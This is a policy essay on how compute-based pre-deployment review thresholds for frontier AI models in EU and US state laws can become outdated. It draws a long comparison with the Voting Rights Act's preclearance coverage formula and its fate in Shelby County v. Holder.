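# Keeping pre-deployment review triggers for AI from becoming obsolete

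## What a review trigger is and how it goes out of date

A review trigger is the legal rule that decides whether an AI model, or the company that built it, is subject to examination or other duties before the model's release. Governments use triggers because developers release far more models than any agency could study, and most pose little danger. Most AI triggers are fixed numbers, usually an amount of computation used in training. Because the technology changes quickly, a number that picks out the most powerful models one year may pick out a quite different group three years later. The best-documented case of lawmakers letting a trigger go out of date comes from an older American law, the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

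A permit rule for garden sheds shows the parts of a trigger. Suppose a town requires a permit for any shed with a floor area above 12 square metres. The town worries about fire and collapse but cannot judge those risks from a sketch, so it uses floor area as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for them. The line, the value above which the trigger applies, is 12 square metres. A sturdy, empty shed of 15 square metres needs a permit although it endangers nobody, which is over-inclusion. A shed of 8 square metres with a wood stove and home-made wiring needs no permit, which is under-inclusion. Lowering the line to 7 would catch the shed with the stove, but also dozens of harmless sheds. To reduce both errors at once, the town would need a better proxy, such as a question about stoves and wiring, and somebody would have to check the answers.

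AI review triggers work as thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. Other fields use them too. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules there. The report calls all such thresholds imperfect, because most risks rise gradually, with no jump at the cutoff, and because rule-makers end up basing the rule on what they can measure.

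### Training compute

An AI model of the kind these laws cover consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model's outputs fit the examples it receives. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for more than 3,000 years to reach California's threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

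Lawmakers use training compute as a trigger because they expect models trained with more computation to be more capable, and more capable models to do more harm if something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues describe compute as a measure of cost that stands in for some mix of capability, misuse and later damage. A developer can estimate it before training begins, since it has to budget for the chips, so a company that will cross the threshold has time to prepare. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. However, outsiders find compute hard to check because they would need to see how the developer uses its machines, while they can often rerun a capability test themselves.

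### What a trigger can switch on

Crossing a threshold has no consequence until a law attaches a duty to it. Five kinds of duty matter here, and they differ mainly in how much they can delay a release.

The lightest obligation is notice, where the developer informs an authority. The European Commission's *Article 52*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU's test, or of learning that the model will meet it. Publication makes the information available to everyone. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a model's deployment, so a company can post the report and release the model at the same time.

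Testing by outsiders goes further because they examine the model itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give federal agencies early access for this purpose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, but the auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety plans and disclosure, and the audit provision does not require the auditor to test a model.

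A waiting period requires the developer to delay a release for a set time so that officials can study it, after which the developer may go ahead. Under an approval requirement, the developer cannot lawfully release until a government body or court agrees, and it can refuse. In voting law, this is called preclearance. The power to refuse distinguishes approval from lighter requirements.

An inaccurate trigger does more harm when the duty it imposes is heavier. If a trigger wrongly catches a harmless model and the duty is to give notice, the developer loses perhaps a few days to legal work. If the duty is to get approval, customers wait for a harmless product while the agency uses scarce experts to review it. A loose trigger that is tolerable for notice may be indefensible for approval, so a lawmaker who makes the duty heavier has reason to reconsider the trigger.

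### The main AI triggers in December 2026

The main triggers are in five legal texts, two of which have not yet taken effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its heaviest duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The three state laws use the same definition of a frontier model and the same revenue test to identify "large" developers, which have heavier duties.

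| Trigger | Measure | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Training compute; the Commission can also designate models by other criteria | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks; risk assessment and mitigation; incident reports | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; company revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Transparency report by the time of release; incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
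| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability in classified tests | Set by the Director of the National Security Agency | Voluntary: federal access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Signed 2 June 2026 |

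Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the regulated party proves otherwise. When the company notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the duties to assess risk and report incidents.

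None of the five is strictly a prior-approval rule. The EU procedure includes a notice, a rebuttal and a published list of models, but it does not make a release wait for the Commission's consent. The provisions most like a licence are in New York and Illinois, where a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement required by New York's Act covers the company's identity, addresses, principal owners and contacts. The filing does not depend on any official's judgement of the model, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

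The executive order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement for new AI models. That sentence limits what agencies can claim to do under the order, but Congress could still pass a prior-approval law. Pressure for one may grow. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that models have undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow deployment.

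### Three ways a trigger goes out of date

A trigger that fits its purpose when it takes effect can fit it badly a few years later, even if its wording hasn't changed.

A trigger can go out of date because its proxy no longer tracks the risk. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, describes several ways this happens to training compute. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one, for instance by distillation (training the small model on the large one's outputs), and keep much of the capability with a fraction of the compute. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computation after training, while answering questions. As a result, two equally capable models may fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

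If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after about three years and four months a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25, and would have no obligations under a 10^26 rule. The halving rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect. New York's legislators at first expressly covered distilled models, but according to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch the efficient models also catches many weak ones that developers trained inefficiently. Solving it fully requires a different or additional measure.

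The number of parties a trigger covers can also drift far from what lawmakers intended. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, introduced the 10^26 threshold when no model on the market had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3 became the first to do so, in February 2025. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Cheaper and faster chips push the count up, but it can also fall if developers find ways to build strong models with less training.

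Whether this growth in the number of covered models is a fault depends on the trigger's purpose. If the purpose is to track the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as they improve. SB 53's findings describe tracking "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and a rule that catches 200 models would do that badly. But the findings also acknowledge that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. A threshold meant to mark a level of danger should stay at that level however many models cross it, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when 199 others can do the same. The Center for Data Innovation treats the growing count as over-inclusion, which is right only for the first purpose. SB 53's revenue test reduces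 the problem in practice, since its heavier duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Finally, a trigger can go out of date because nobody updates the data behind its threshold. The threshold may still be a good one, but no one can show that it is. California, New York and Illinois copied the 10^26 figure from the 2023 order into their laws, and a draft federal bill uses it too. The Center for Data Innovation argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis. Copying the figure made the laws consistent with one another, but it also carried over any weakness in the original.

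The laws do provide for review. The European Commission must amend the AI Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, using delegated acts, which are rules the Act empowers it to adopt. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10^25. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. New York's first report, with any recommended updates, is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due in January 2029. All three state reviews produce only advice, which the legislatures are free to ignore. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to provide for replacing the measure itself where necessary, as well as changing its value.

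### Why a voting-rights law is a useful comparison

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act forbade certain states and counties to change any voting rule until the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington had cleared the change. The coverage formula in Section 4(b) decided which places needed this preclearance. The original formula covered places that used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered or fewer than half voted in the 1964 presidential election. Low participation was a proxy for racial discrimination at the polls.

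The regime ran for 48 years, until the Supreme Court struck down its formula in *Shelby County v. Holder* in 2013 because the formula rested on decades-old data. Its history covers the heaviest kind of duty, a numerical trigger, repeated decisions by Congress about whether to update that trigger, and a ruling on what happens when the updates stop. AI law has no comparable history yet, because the oldest duties in the table have applied only since August 2025. Every legal lesson from preclearance is limited, though, because it bound states, which have constitutional claims against Congress that an AI company does not have.

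## Preclearance and its coverage formula, 1965 to 2006

Congress turned to preclearance in 1965 because ordinary lawsuits had failed to open the polls to Black voters in the South. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. But from 1890, seven Southern states adopted literacy tests and similar requirements to keep Black citizens from voting, and registrars applied them unequally. Chief Justice Warren gave examples in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that upheld the Voting Rights Act. A Louisiana registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as proof that a white applicant could interpret the state constitution. In Forrest County, Mississippi, the registrar turned away six Black applicants with university degrees.

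Laws passed in 1957, 1960 and 1964 made it easier for the Justice Department to sue over such practices, one county or state at a time. Preparing a single suit could take 6,000 hours of work on registration records, and local officials had many ways to delay it. In Dallas County, Alabama, where Selma is, the Department litigated for four years and won two findings of widespread discrimination. In that time the number of registered Black voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age.

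Winning in court often achieved little, because officials could switch to a different device. A federal appeals court ordered the registrars of Forrest County to give Black applicants the same help that white applicants got, and to overlook minor errors. Mississippi's legislature promptly required all applicants to complete the form without help or error, and added a good-morals requirement. The Justice Department then needed a new lawsuit to challenge the new rules. Preclearance instead suspended each new rule until the state had justified it. In Warren's words, Congress could shift "the advantage of time and inertia" to the victims.

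### How Section 5 worked

Section 5 applied to any "standard, practice, or procedure with respect to voting" that differed from the rules in force on 1 November 1964. The Act made no exception for small changes or helpful ones. When South Carolina moved its poll closing time from 6 p.m. to 7 p.m. in 1965, the change needed clearance, although the Attorney General told the Court that he did not object to it. Section 5 also covered new district maps and the annexation of suburbs by cities.

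A state or county that wanted to make a change could submit it to the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object. If the 60 days passed without an objection, the change could take effect. Alternatively, the jurisdiction could ask a panel of three federal judges in Washington, D.C., for a judgment, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The Act set no deadline for the judges. Clearance by either route did not protect the change from a later lawsuit.

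Section 5 required the jurisdiction to prove that its change was not meant to restrict anyone's vote on racial grounds and would not have that effect, whereas in an ordinary voting suit the plaintiff must prove discrimination.

*The Voting Rights Act of 1965, As Amended* (Laney and Whitaker, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the Supreme Court interpreted that standard. In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Court held that a change had a forbidden effect only if it left minority voters worse off than before, which lawyers call retrogression. If Black voters in a city could elect one of seven council members, a new map would pass if they could still elect one, even if a fairer map would let them elect two, but would fail if they could elect none. The reviewer therefore had to compare the new rule with the old one, without deciding what an ideal rule would be.

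Two later rulings made clearance easier to get. In 2000 the Court held that Section 5 did not block a plan with a discriminatory purpose if the plan was not meant to make minority voters worse off. In 2003 it let states eliminate some districts where minority voters were almost certain to elect their candidate if the states added a larger number where those voters had only a chance. Congress rejected both rulings in 2006 by barring changes with any discriminatory purpose and changes that reduced minority voters' ability to elect the candidates they preferred.

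### The formula, applied to Mississippi and Texas

Most of the country never had to submit voting changes for preclearance. The coverage formula had two conditions, a voting test and low participation, and a federal official decided whether each was met. The Attorney General determined whether a state, or a county considered separately, had maintained a "test or device" on 1 November 1964. The Director of the Census determined whether fewer than 50% of its voting-age residents were registered on that date, or fewer than 50% voted in that month's presidential election.

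A "test or device" meant any requirement that would-be voters show they could read, write, understand or interpret something; show some education or knowledge; prove good moral character; or have registered voters vouch for them. Neither finding directly involved race. Courts could not review the findings, which took effect when published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

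The Fair Elections Legal Network's *The Original Voter Suppression Data* (2015) reports that 21 states had a test in 1964. No state with registration figures had fewer than half of its voting-age residents registered, but several, including Alabama and Mississippi, had no such figures. In practice, turnout decided which of the 21 states the formula covered.

Mississippi had tests, and 34.0% of its voting-age residents voted, the lowest share of any state. It met both conditions and came under Section 5. Turnout in Texas was 44.1%, lower than the 46.9% in Louisiana, which was covered. But Texas had no test or device in the Act's sense, so it did not meet the first condition and could still change its voting rules without preclearance. A poll tax did not count as a test, although by early 1966 the federal government and Texas were in court over the state's poll tax under a separate section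 of the Act.

Coverage also depended on whether turnout was measured by state or by county. North Carolina had a test and a statewide turnout of 51.5%, so it was not covered as a state, but 26 of its counties fell below 50% and came under Section 5 on their own. Alaska had a test and turnout of 43.7%, so the formula covered it, though Congress had no evidence of discrimination there. The Justice Department soon agreed to release Alaska. The formula missed Texas, where Congress later found discrimination against Spanish-speaking voters.

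### Why the Supreme Court upheld the formula in 1966

South Carolina argued that the formula was badly designed and ignored local conditions unrelated to race. Warren called these arguments "largely beside the point" because Congress had begun with places where it had evidence of discrimination. Federal courts had repeatedly found discrimination in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Congress had more fragmentary evidence from Georgia, South Carolina and much of North Carolina.

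All six had used voting tests, and in all of them turnout in 1964 was at least 12 points below the national average. Both features were clearly linked to discrimination, since officials had long used tests to exclude Black citizens, and exclusion lowers turnout. Warren concluded that the formula was "rational in both practice and theory", and that Congress could also apply it to the few other places that met its criteria, unless they proved themselves free of recent discrimination.

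The Court held that the formula could leave out some places because a law need not attack every part of a problem at once. The record also showed no recent discrimination through tests in any place left out. Places wrongly covered could apply for release. The Court accepted the ban on judicial review of the findings that triggered coverage because they consisted of census statistics and a routine reading of state statutes, which were unlikely to cause serious dispute. South Carolina could not invoke due process or the ban on bills of attainder (laws that declare someone guilty without a trial). These protect private parties and not states, so a company challenging an AI review trigger could at least raise them.

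The legal standard was lenient, allowing Congress to use "any rational means" against the states to enforce the ban on racial discrimination in voting. But the Court approved a formula that Congress had fitted to a list of known offenders, using nine-month-old election figures. Its reasoning supports the same formula much less once the list and the figures are decades old.

### What each renewal did with the data

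Congress wrote Section 5 as a temporary measure that would expire after five years. It then renewed the section four times.

| Year | Period | Elections in the formula | Age of the newest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 years | 1964 | 9 months |
| 1970 | 5 years | 1964 or 1968 | Under 2 years |
| 1975 | 7 years | 1964, 1968 or 1972 | Under 3 years |
| 1982 | 25 years | Unchanged | Nearly 10 years |
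| 2006 | 25 years | Unchanged | Nearly 34 years |

The 1970 and 1975 updates added the 1968 and 1972 elections to the formula and kept 1964, so a place came under Section 5 if it met the test for any of the three. A county covered on its 1964 figures therefore stayed covered regardless of its 1972 turnout, unless it won release through a separate procedure. The Justice Department's rules for Section 5, *28 CFR Part 51*, list only these three dates. Laney and Whitaker mention a further change to 1980, but their own statement of the formula also stops at 1972.

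The House Judiciary Committee's *Fannie Lou Hamer, Rosa Parks, and Coretta Scott King Voting Rights Act* (2006), its report on the last renewal, recounts how Congress justified the earlier ones. In 1970 Congress wanted a "cooling off period" in which the habit of discrimination could fade. In 1975 it called minority voters' progress "modest and spotty" and widened the definition of a test. English-only election materials counted as a test wherever more than 5% of voting-age citizens belonged to a single language minority, meaning American Indians, Asian Americans, Alaskan Natives or people of Spanish heritage. This brought in Texas, Arizona and, once again, Alaska. Texas's turnout had already been below the 50% line in 1964, so Congress could not have covered the state by moving that line and had to change the definition of a test instead.

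By 1982, Congress was also worried about racially drawn district lines and at-large elections, in which a whole city votes for every seat so that a majority can win them all. These practices make minority votes count for less without stopping anyone from voting, so they do not show up in registration and turnout figures. Congress nevertheless kept the old measure and data, and extended preclearance for 25 years, more than three times as long as any earlier period.

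The 1982 law required Congress to reconsider the regime after 15 years, in 1997, but did not make the regime lapse or change if Congress took no action. *The Voting Rights Act* (Garrett, 2023), a history written for Congress, lists no amendment between 1992 and 2006.

### Bailout and bail-in

In 1982 Congress expected another mechanism, bailout, to correct the formula's results. Bailout was the procedure by which a covered place could win release. Under the 1965 Act, a state, or a county covered separately from its state, had to ask the federal court in Washington to declare that it had not used a test to discriminate in the previous five years. The Attorney General had to consent if he had no reason to believe otherwise. By early 1966 Alaska, three Arizona counties and one Idaho county had applied. Release was not always permanent. The 1970 renewal brought Alaska back under coverage, and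 the Justice Department agreed to its release. The 1975 renewal covered Alaska again, and the Department successfully opposed its release.

Congress rewrote the procedure in 1982, with effect from August 1984. For the first time, a county inside a covered state could apply on its own. But the applicant now had to show a clean record over ten years:

- It had used no test or device.
- It had submitted every voting change for review.
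- Neither the Attorney General nor the court had rejected any of its changes.
- It had lost no lawsuit over voting discrimination, had settled none by agreeing to stop a discriminatory practice, and had none pending.
- The federal government had sent it no examiners, the officials who registered voters when local registrars would not.

Congress expected most covered places to use the new procedure, so that few would remain under Section 5 after 25 years. By April 2006 only eight counties and three cities, all in Virginia, had won release under it. One reason may be that each place had to sue in Washington at its own expense. In 2006 Representative Lynn Westmoreland of Georgia proposed that the Attorney General check every covered place each year and tell it whether it qualified for release. The House rejected the proposal 302 to 118, after a debate that included its cost to the Justice Department.

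Bail-in, under Section 3(c), allowed a court that found a state or county had violated the Fifteenth Amendment to place it under preclearance for as long as the court thought appropriate. The jurisdiction could then enforce a new voting rule only if that court approved it or the Attorney General did not object within 60 days. The power reached any part of the country and used no formula, so it could not go out of date in the way Section 4(b) did. However, it required somebody to win a lawsuit first, and slow lawsuits were the reason Congress had created preclearance. Before 2013, courts placed only two states, Arkansas and New Mexico, and a small number of counties and cities under it.

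### Why Congress kept the old formula in 2006

Because bailout released so few places, any correction in 2006 had to come from Congress. The House Judiciary Committee held 12 hearings and collected more than 12,000 pages of evidence. It cited hundreds of objections to voting changes since 1982, continuing lawsuits, and tens of thousands of federal observers sent to watch elections in covered places. The committee wrote that this evidence "resembles the evidence before Congress in 1965". That claim is hard to reconcile with the committee's own chart of registration rates. In Mississippi, the gap between white and Black registration had shrunk from 63.2 percentage points in March 1965 to 6.3 in November 1988, and in Louisiana, Black residents had become slightly more likely than white residents to register.

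The committee credited the Act for these gains and argued that discrimination had become subtler. Much of its evidence came only from places already under Section 5, including individual reports on 11 of the 16 states covered in whole or in part. Such reports can show that discrimination persists in a covered state, but to justify a formula, Congress also needed to know whether discrimination was worse there than in the states the formula left out.

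Representative Charles Norwood of Georgia offered the only amendment that would have updated the formula. It would have covered any place that used a test, or where registration or turnout had fallen below 50% in any of the last three presidential elections, with the three-election period moving forward after each election. According to Norwood's case for the amendment in Vote Smart's *New Analysis Shows Norwood Amendment Expands Voting Rights Act Protections*, a place with no violations over three presidential elections would have left coverage automatically, without a lawsuit, and a new violation would have brought it back at once.

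Updating the registration and turnout figures would have changed which states were covered. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposed Norwood's amendment, calculated that Hawaii would be the only state fully covered. Laney and Whitaker confirm that Hawaii would have qualified, since 47.4% of its voting-age citizens were registered in 1996 and 44.1% voted in 2000. They add that nobody had the data to say which counties elsewhere would qualify. Hawaii had never been under Section 5, while Mississippi and Alabama would no longer have been covered as whole states. Norwood was right that the old data were out of date, but registration and turnout no longer measured the kind of discrimination that Congress was worried about, so newer figures would not have made the formula accurate.

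Writing a better formula would have meant choosing new measures, and with them a new list of states, while agreement on renewal was fragile. In *Vote Yes on Voting Rights Act Reauthorization Act and Oppose All Amendments* (2006), a letter to House members, the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, a large coalition of civil rights groups, called Norwood's amendment a repeal of Section 5. The coalition threatened to oppose the whole bill if the House adopted any amendment. The House defeated Norwood's by 318 votes to 96. It also rejected, by 288 to 134, a proposal to renew the regime for about ten years instead of 25, which would have forced Congress to look at the formula again by 2016. Representative James Sensenbrenner, the bill's sponsor, opposed the shorter renewal on the grounds that it would take 25 years to measure meaningful change. The House then passed the bill by 390 to 33, and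 the Senate by 98 to 0.

Persily (2007), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of the New Voting Rights Act*, writes that that near-unanimity hid serious disagreement between the parties, chiefly about the new standard of review. Persily thought the law took the only form that was politically possible, despite widespread doubts about the formula. The disagreement became public only after the vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Fannie Lou Hamer, Rosa Parks, Coretta Scott King, and Cesar E. Chavez* (2006), is dated 26 July, six days after the Senate passed the bill.

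The same law did modernize a different trigger. Section 203 of the Act determines which places must provide election materials in languages other than English, and it had relied on the long form of the ten-yearly census. The 2006 law moved it to a rolling five-year average from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts every year. The *Daily Floor Briefing* (2006) for House members explained that the Bureau was about to stop using the long form, so the census would no longer supply the data. Nothing similar forced Congress to replace the figures in Section 4(b), because the election results of 1964, 1968 and 1972 would always be available.

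## Why the Supreme Court struck down the formula, and what might have saved it

The first challenge to the 2006 renewal came from Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District Number One, a small Texas district with an elected board and no known history of discrimination. Because the formula covered Texas, the district needed clearance before it could change anything about its board elections. It sued for bailout, and argued that Section 5 was unconstitutional if the Act did not let the district apply.

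The Act defined a "political subdivision" as a county or another body that registers voters. The district registered no voters, so the trial court ruled that it could not seek bailout. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Northwest Austin Municipal Utility District Number One v. Holder* (2009). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that the definition did not limit who could seek bailout, so any local government in a covered state could apply from then on. He noted that only 17 of more than 12,000 covered jurisdictions had bailed out since 1982, and he doubted that Congress had intended the procedure to have so little effect.

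This ruling put off the constitutional question, but Roberts made the justices' doubts plain. He wrote that the Act "imposes current burdens and must be justified by current needs", and that if a law treats states differently, its coverage must be shown to be closely enough related to the problem it targets. The formula's data were more than 35 years old, and the racial gap in registration and turnout was now smaller in the states first covered than in the country as a whole. Roberts also quoted Persily's judgement that political feasibility was about the best defence of the formula. Only Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to strike down Section 5 at once.

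Congress left the formula alone for the next four years, with the political obstacles of 2006 still in place. Bailout became more common, and by 2013 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg could cite nearly 200 releases, although that figure may include the towns inside each released county. More than 11,000 jurisdictions were still under preclearance.

One of them was Shelby County, Alabama, which sued in 2010. It had not applied for bailout, because the Attorney General had recently objected to voting changes in the county. Two lower courts upheld the Act, though the appeals court called the formula "a close question".

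### The majority's argument

The Court ruled for the county in *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* on 25 June 2013, by five votes to four. Roberts's opinion starts from the principle that the Constitution leaves states broad power to run elections, and that the federal government has no general right to veto their laws in advance. Section 5 gave it that right over nine states and a number of counties elsewhere. A covered state could spend months or years getting permission for a law that its neighbour could adopt immediately. Roberts treated this as a departure from the "equal sovereignty" of the states, a protection that companies do not have.

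Equal sovereignty is the weakest step in the argument as a matter of precedent. In 1966 the Court held that the principle concerned only the terms on which states join the Union. Roberts acknowledged that ruling but said the principle was still "highly pertinent" when Congress treats states differently, and cited his own 2009 opinion. Ginsburg replied in her dissent that the 2009 passage was a side remark in a case decided on other grounds. She also listed federal laws that treat states differently, including one on sports betting and one on rural drug enforcement.

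Roberts then asked whether the formula was still linked to present conditions. In 1965 it was based on both the cause of exclusion, voting tests, and its effect, low registration and turnout. By 2013 federal law had banned the tests nationwide for more than 40 years. To show how far the effect had faded, he compared white and Black registration rates in the six states the formula originally covered in full. The figures below give the white rate minus the Black rate, in percentage points.

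| State | 1965 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 49.9 | 0.9 |
| Georgia | 35.2 | −0.7 |
| Louisiana | 48.9 | 4.0 |
| Mississippi | 63.2 | −3.8 |
| South Carolina | 38.4 | 3.3 |
| Virginia | 22.8 | 10.8 |

In Georgia and Mississippi, Black residents had become more likely than white residents to register to vote. Virginia had the largest remaining gap, yet every place that had won release under the 1982 bailout rules by April 2006 was in Virginia. Registration gaps were evidently a poor guide to which places had clean legal records. This supports Roberts's view that the formula measured the wrong thing, but it also weakens his use of the same gaps to show that the problem had shrunk.

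Roberts also compared objection rates. The Attorney General objected to 14.2% of proposed voting changes in the first decade of Section 5 and to 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. Roberts took the first figure from the House committee's report and the second from the Senate committee's, so the two may be based on slightly different ways of counting changes.

Even if the figures are comparable, this hit rate, the share of reviews that find a problem, depends on how many harmless changes jurisdictions submit. If an office objects to 20 of 140 changes in one year and 20 of 12,500 many years later, its hit rate falls from about 14% to 0.16%, even though it stops just as many harmful changes. Because Section 5 covered even trivial changes, the number of routine submissions could grow very large.

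The government's first fallback argument was that Congress had chosen the states first in 1965 and then found criteria to describe them, so the criteria did not need to make sense on their own. Roberts answered that the Court had upheld the formula in 1966 because voting tests and low turnout were relevant to discrimination. The government also argued that the formula could stand as long as some discrimination remained in the places it had originally identified, however those places compared with the rest of the country. Roberts rejected this too, saying that a law that treats states differently has to compare them as they are now.

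In 2006 Congress collected thousands of pages of evidence on current conditions. Roberts did not think it showed anything like the discrimination of 1965, but his main objection was that Congress had re-enacted the formula without taking that evidence into account. Most of the new evidence concerned district lines and at-large elections, while the formula still measured voting tests and access to the ballot. He wrote that if Congress had started afresh in 2006, it plainly could not have adopted this formula.

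The Court struck down only Section 4(b). Roberts wrote that the Court issued no holding on Section 5 and that Congress could draft another formula based on current conditions. Section 5 remained law, but it applied only to places that Section 4(b) identified, and now there were none. Thomas would have struck down Section 5 as well. Bail-in survived because it does not use the formula, and courts have since imposed it on the cities of Evergreen, Alabama, and Pasadena, Texas.

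### The dissent's argument

Ginsburg, writing for four justices, thought the Court should have asked only whether Congress had chosen a rational means of enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress has the power to enforce. The Court had always applied that test before. She argued that a renewal should pass it more easily than a new law. If preclearance works, evidence of discrimination becomes scarcer and opponents can say the law is no longer needed, while a law that failed would leave plenty of evidence but little reason to renew it.

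She also took the 2006 record much more seriously. The House and Senate had held 21 hearings and compiled more than 15,000 pages. The record included the case of Kilmichael, Mississippi, where in 2001 the mayor and an all-white board of aldermen cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates had come forward. The Justice Department required an election, and the town chose its first Black mayor. In 2003, after Black candidates had won a majority on the Charleston County, South Carolina, school board for the first time, the county proposed electing the board at large. The Department blocked that as well.

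Ginsburg cited 490 objections from 1965 to the 1982 renewal and 626 from then until 2004. The first period lasted 17 years and the second 22, so both averaged between 28 and 29 objections a year. That similar rate weakens the impression that Section 5 had almost nothing left to stop, but it doesn't show that discrimination was growing, and we can't tell from a 22-year total whether objections were declining towards the end.

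Ginsburg attributed the low rate mainly to deterrence, since officials who expect the Justice Department to block a discriminatory change may never propose it. Congress had some direct evidence of this. Jurisdictions had altered or withdrawn more than 800 proposals since 1982, and witnesses described officials consulting the Department informally before submitting anything. Ginsburg wrote that dropping preclearance because few violations got through was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet."

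Roberts objected that however clean the record, defenders could always credit deterrence for it. He was right that you cannot tell from a low hit rate alone whether a population is deterred or harmless. Ginsburg agreed that a bare claim of deterrence would not justify keeping the remedy forever. The 800 altered or withdrawn proposals are better evidence, but a jurisdiction may withdraw a harmless proposal because answering the Department's questions is too burdensome.

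The strongest numbers in the dissent came from the Katz study, a report to Congress on lawsuits under Section 2 of the Act between 1982 and 2004. Section 2 bans racial discrimination in voting everywhere, so covered and uncovered places can be compared. Covered places had less than 25% of the country's population but 56% of the successful suits. Taking the population share as exactly 25%, they had nearly four times as many successful suits per resident as the rest of the country. Suits filed in covered places were also more likely to succeed. Because preclearance should already have stopped the worst changes there, the difference may understate the risk.

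The Katz study compares the covered and uncovered regions as two blocks, but the formula had to justify coverage state by state. Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in the appeals court, broke the cases down by state. He found that the five worst uncovered states had worse records than eight of the covered ones, and that nobody had won a reported Section 2 suit against Arizona or Alaska during the period. The number of suits also depends on where voters can find lawyers and money. The study therefore supports the claim that discrimination was concentrated in the covered region, but it is much weaker evidence that the formula covered the right places. Williams thought that a narrower formula covering Alabama and a few other places with similar records might be defensible.

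Ginsburg thought old data could still identify the right places. Congress had needed a formula in 1965 partly because the formula might cover places Congress knew little about. By 2006 Congress knew which jurisdictions were covered, and only had to ask whether each still belonged on the list. If so, she saw no need to change the formula. This is a good reason to keep a place that Congress has examined, but it cannot justify leaving out a place with an equally bad record that Congress never examined. The 2006 hearings had concentrated on covered places. Ginsburg thought it unfair to make the Act's defenders prove that other states did not have the same problem.

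Shelby County was a poor example of a place the formula covered by mistake. In 2008 the city of Calera, in the county, redrew its map and eliminated its only majority-Black district. The Justice Department objected, but Calera held the election anyway and the Black councilman lost his seat. The Department had to sue to get the district restored. Ginsburg would have upheld the Act as applied to Alabama, and she noted that the Act required courts to cut out any invalid application and keep the rest. Roberts compared the county to a driver stopped under a policy of stopping all redheads. That driver may challenge the policy even if his licence turns out to have expired. Roberts would not narrow the list of covered places himself, because that would mean updating the statute for Congress.

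### What happened when preclearance ended

The ruling made it possible to test the deterrence argument, because it ended preclearance in a known set of places on a known day. Within hours of the 2013 decision, Texas officials announced that they would enforce a voter photo identification law that a federal court had refused to clear in 2012. That summer North Carolina, where Section 5 had applied to 40 counties, passed a law that required photo identification, shortened early voting and ended same-day registration. A federal appeals court struck down its main provisions in 2016, finding that legislators had targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". By then the state had held elections under parts of the law.

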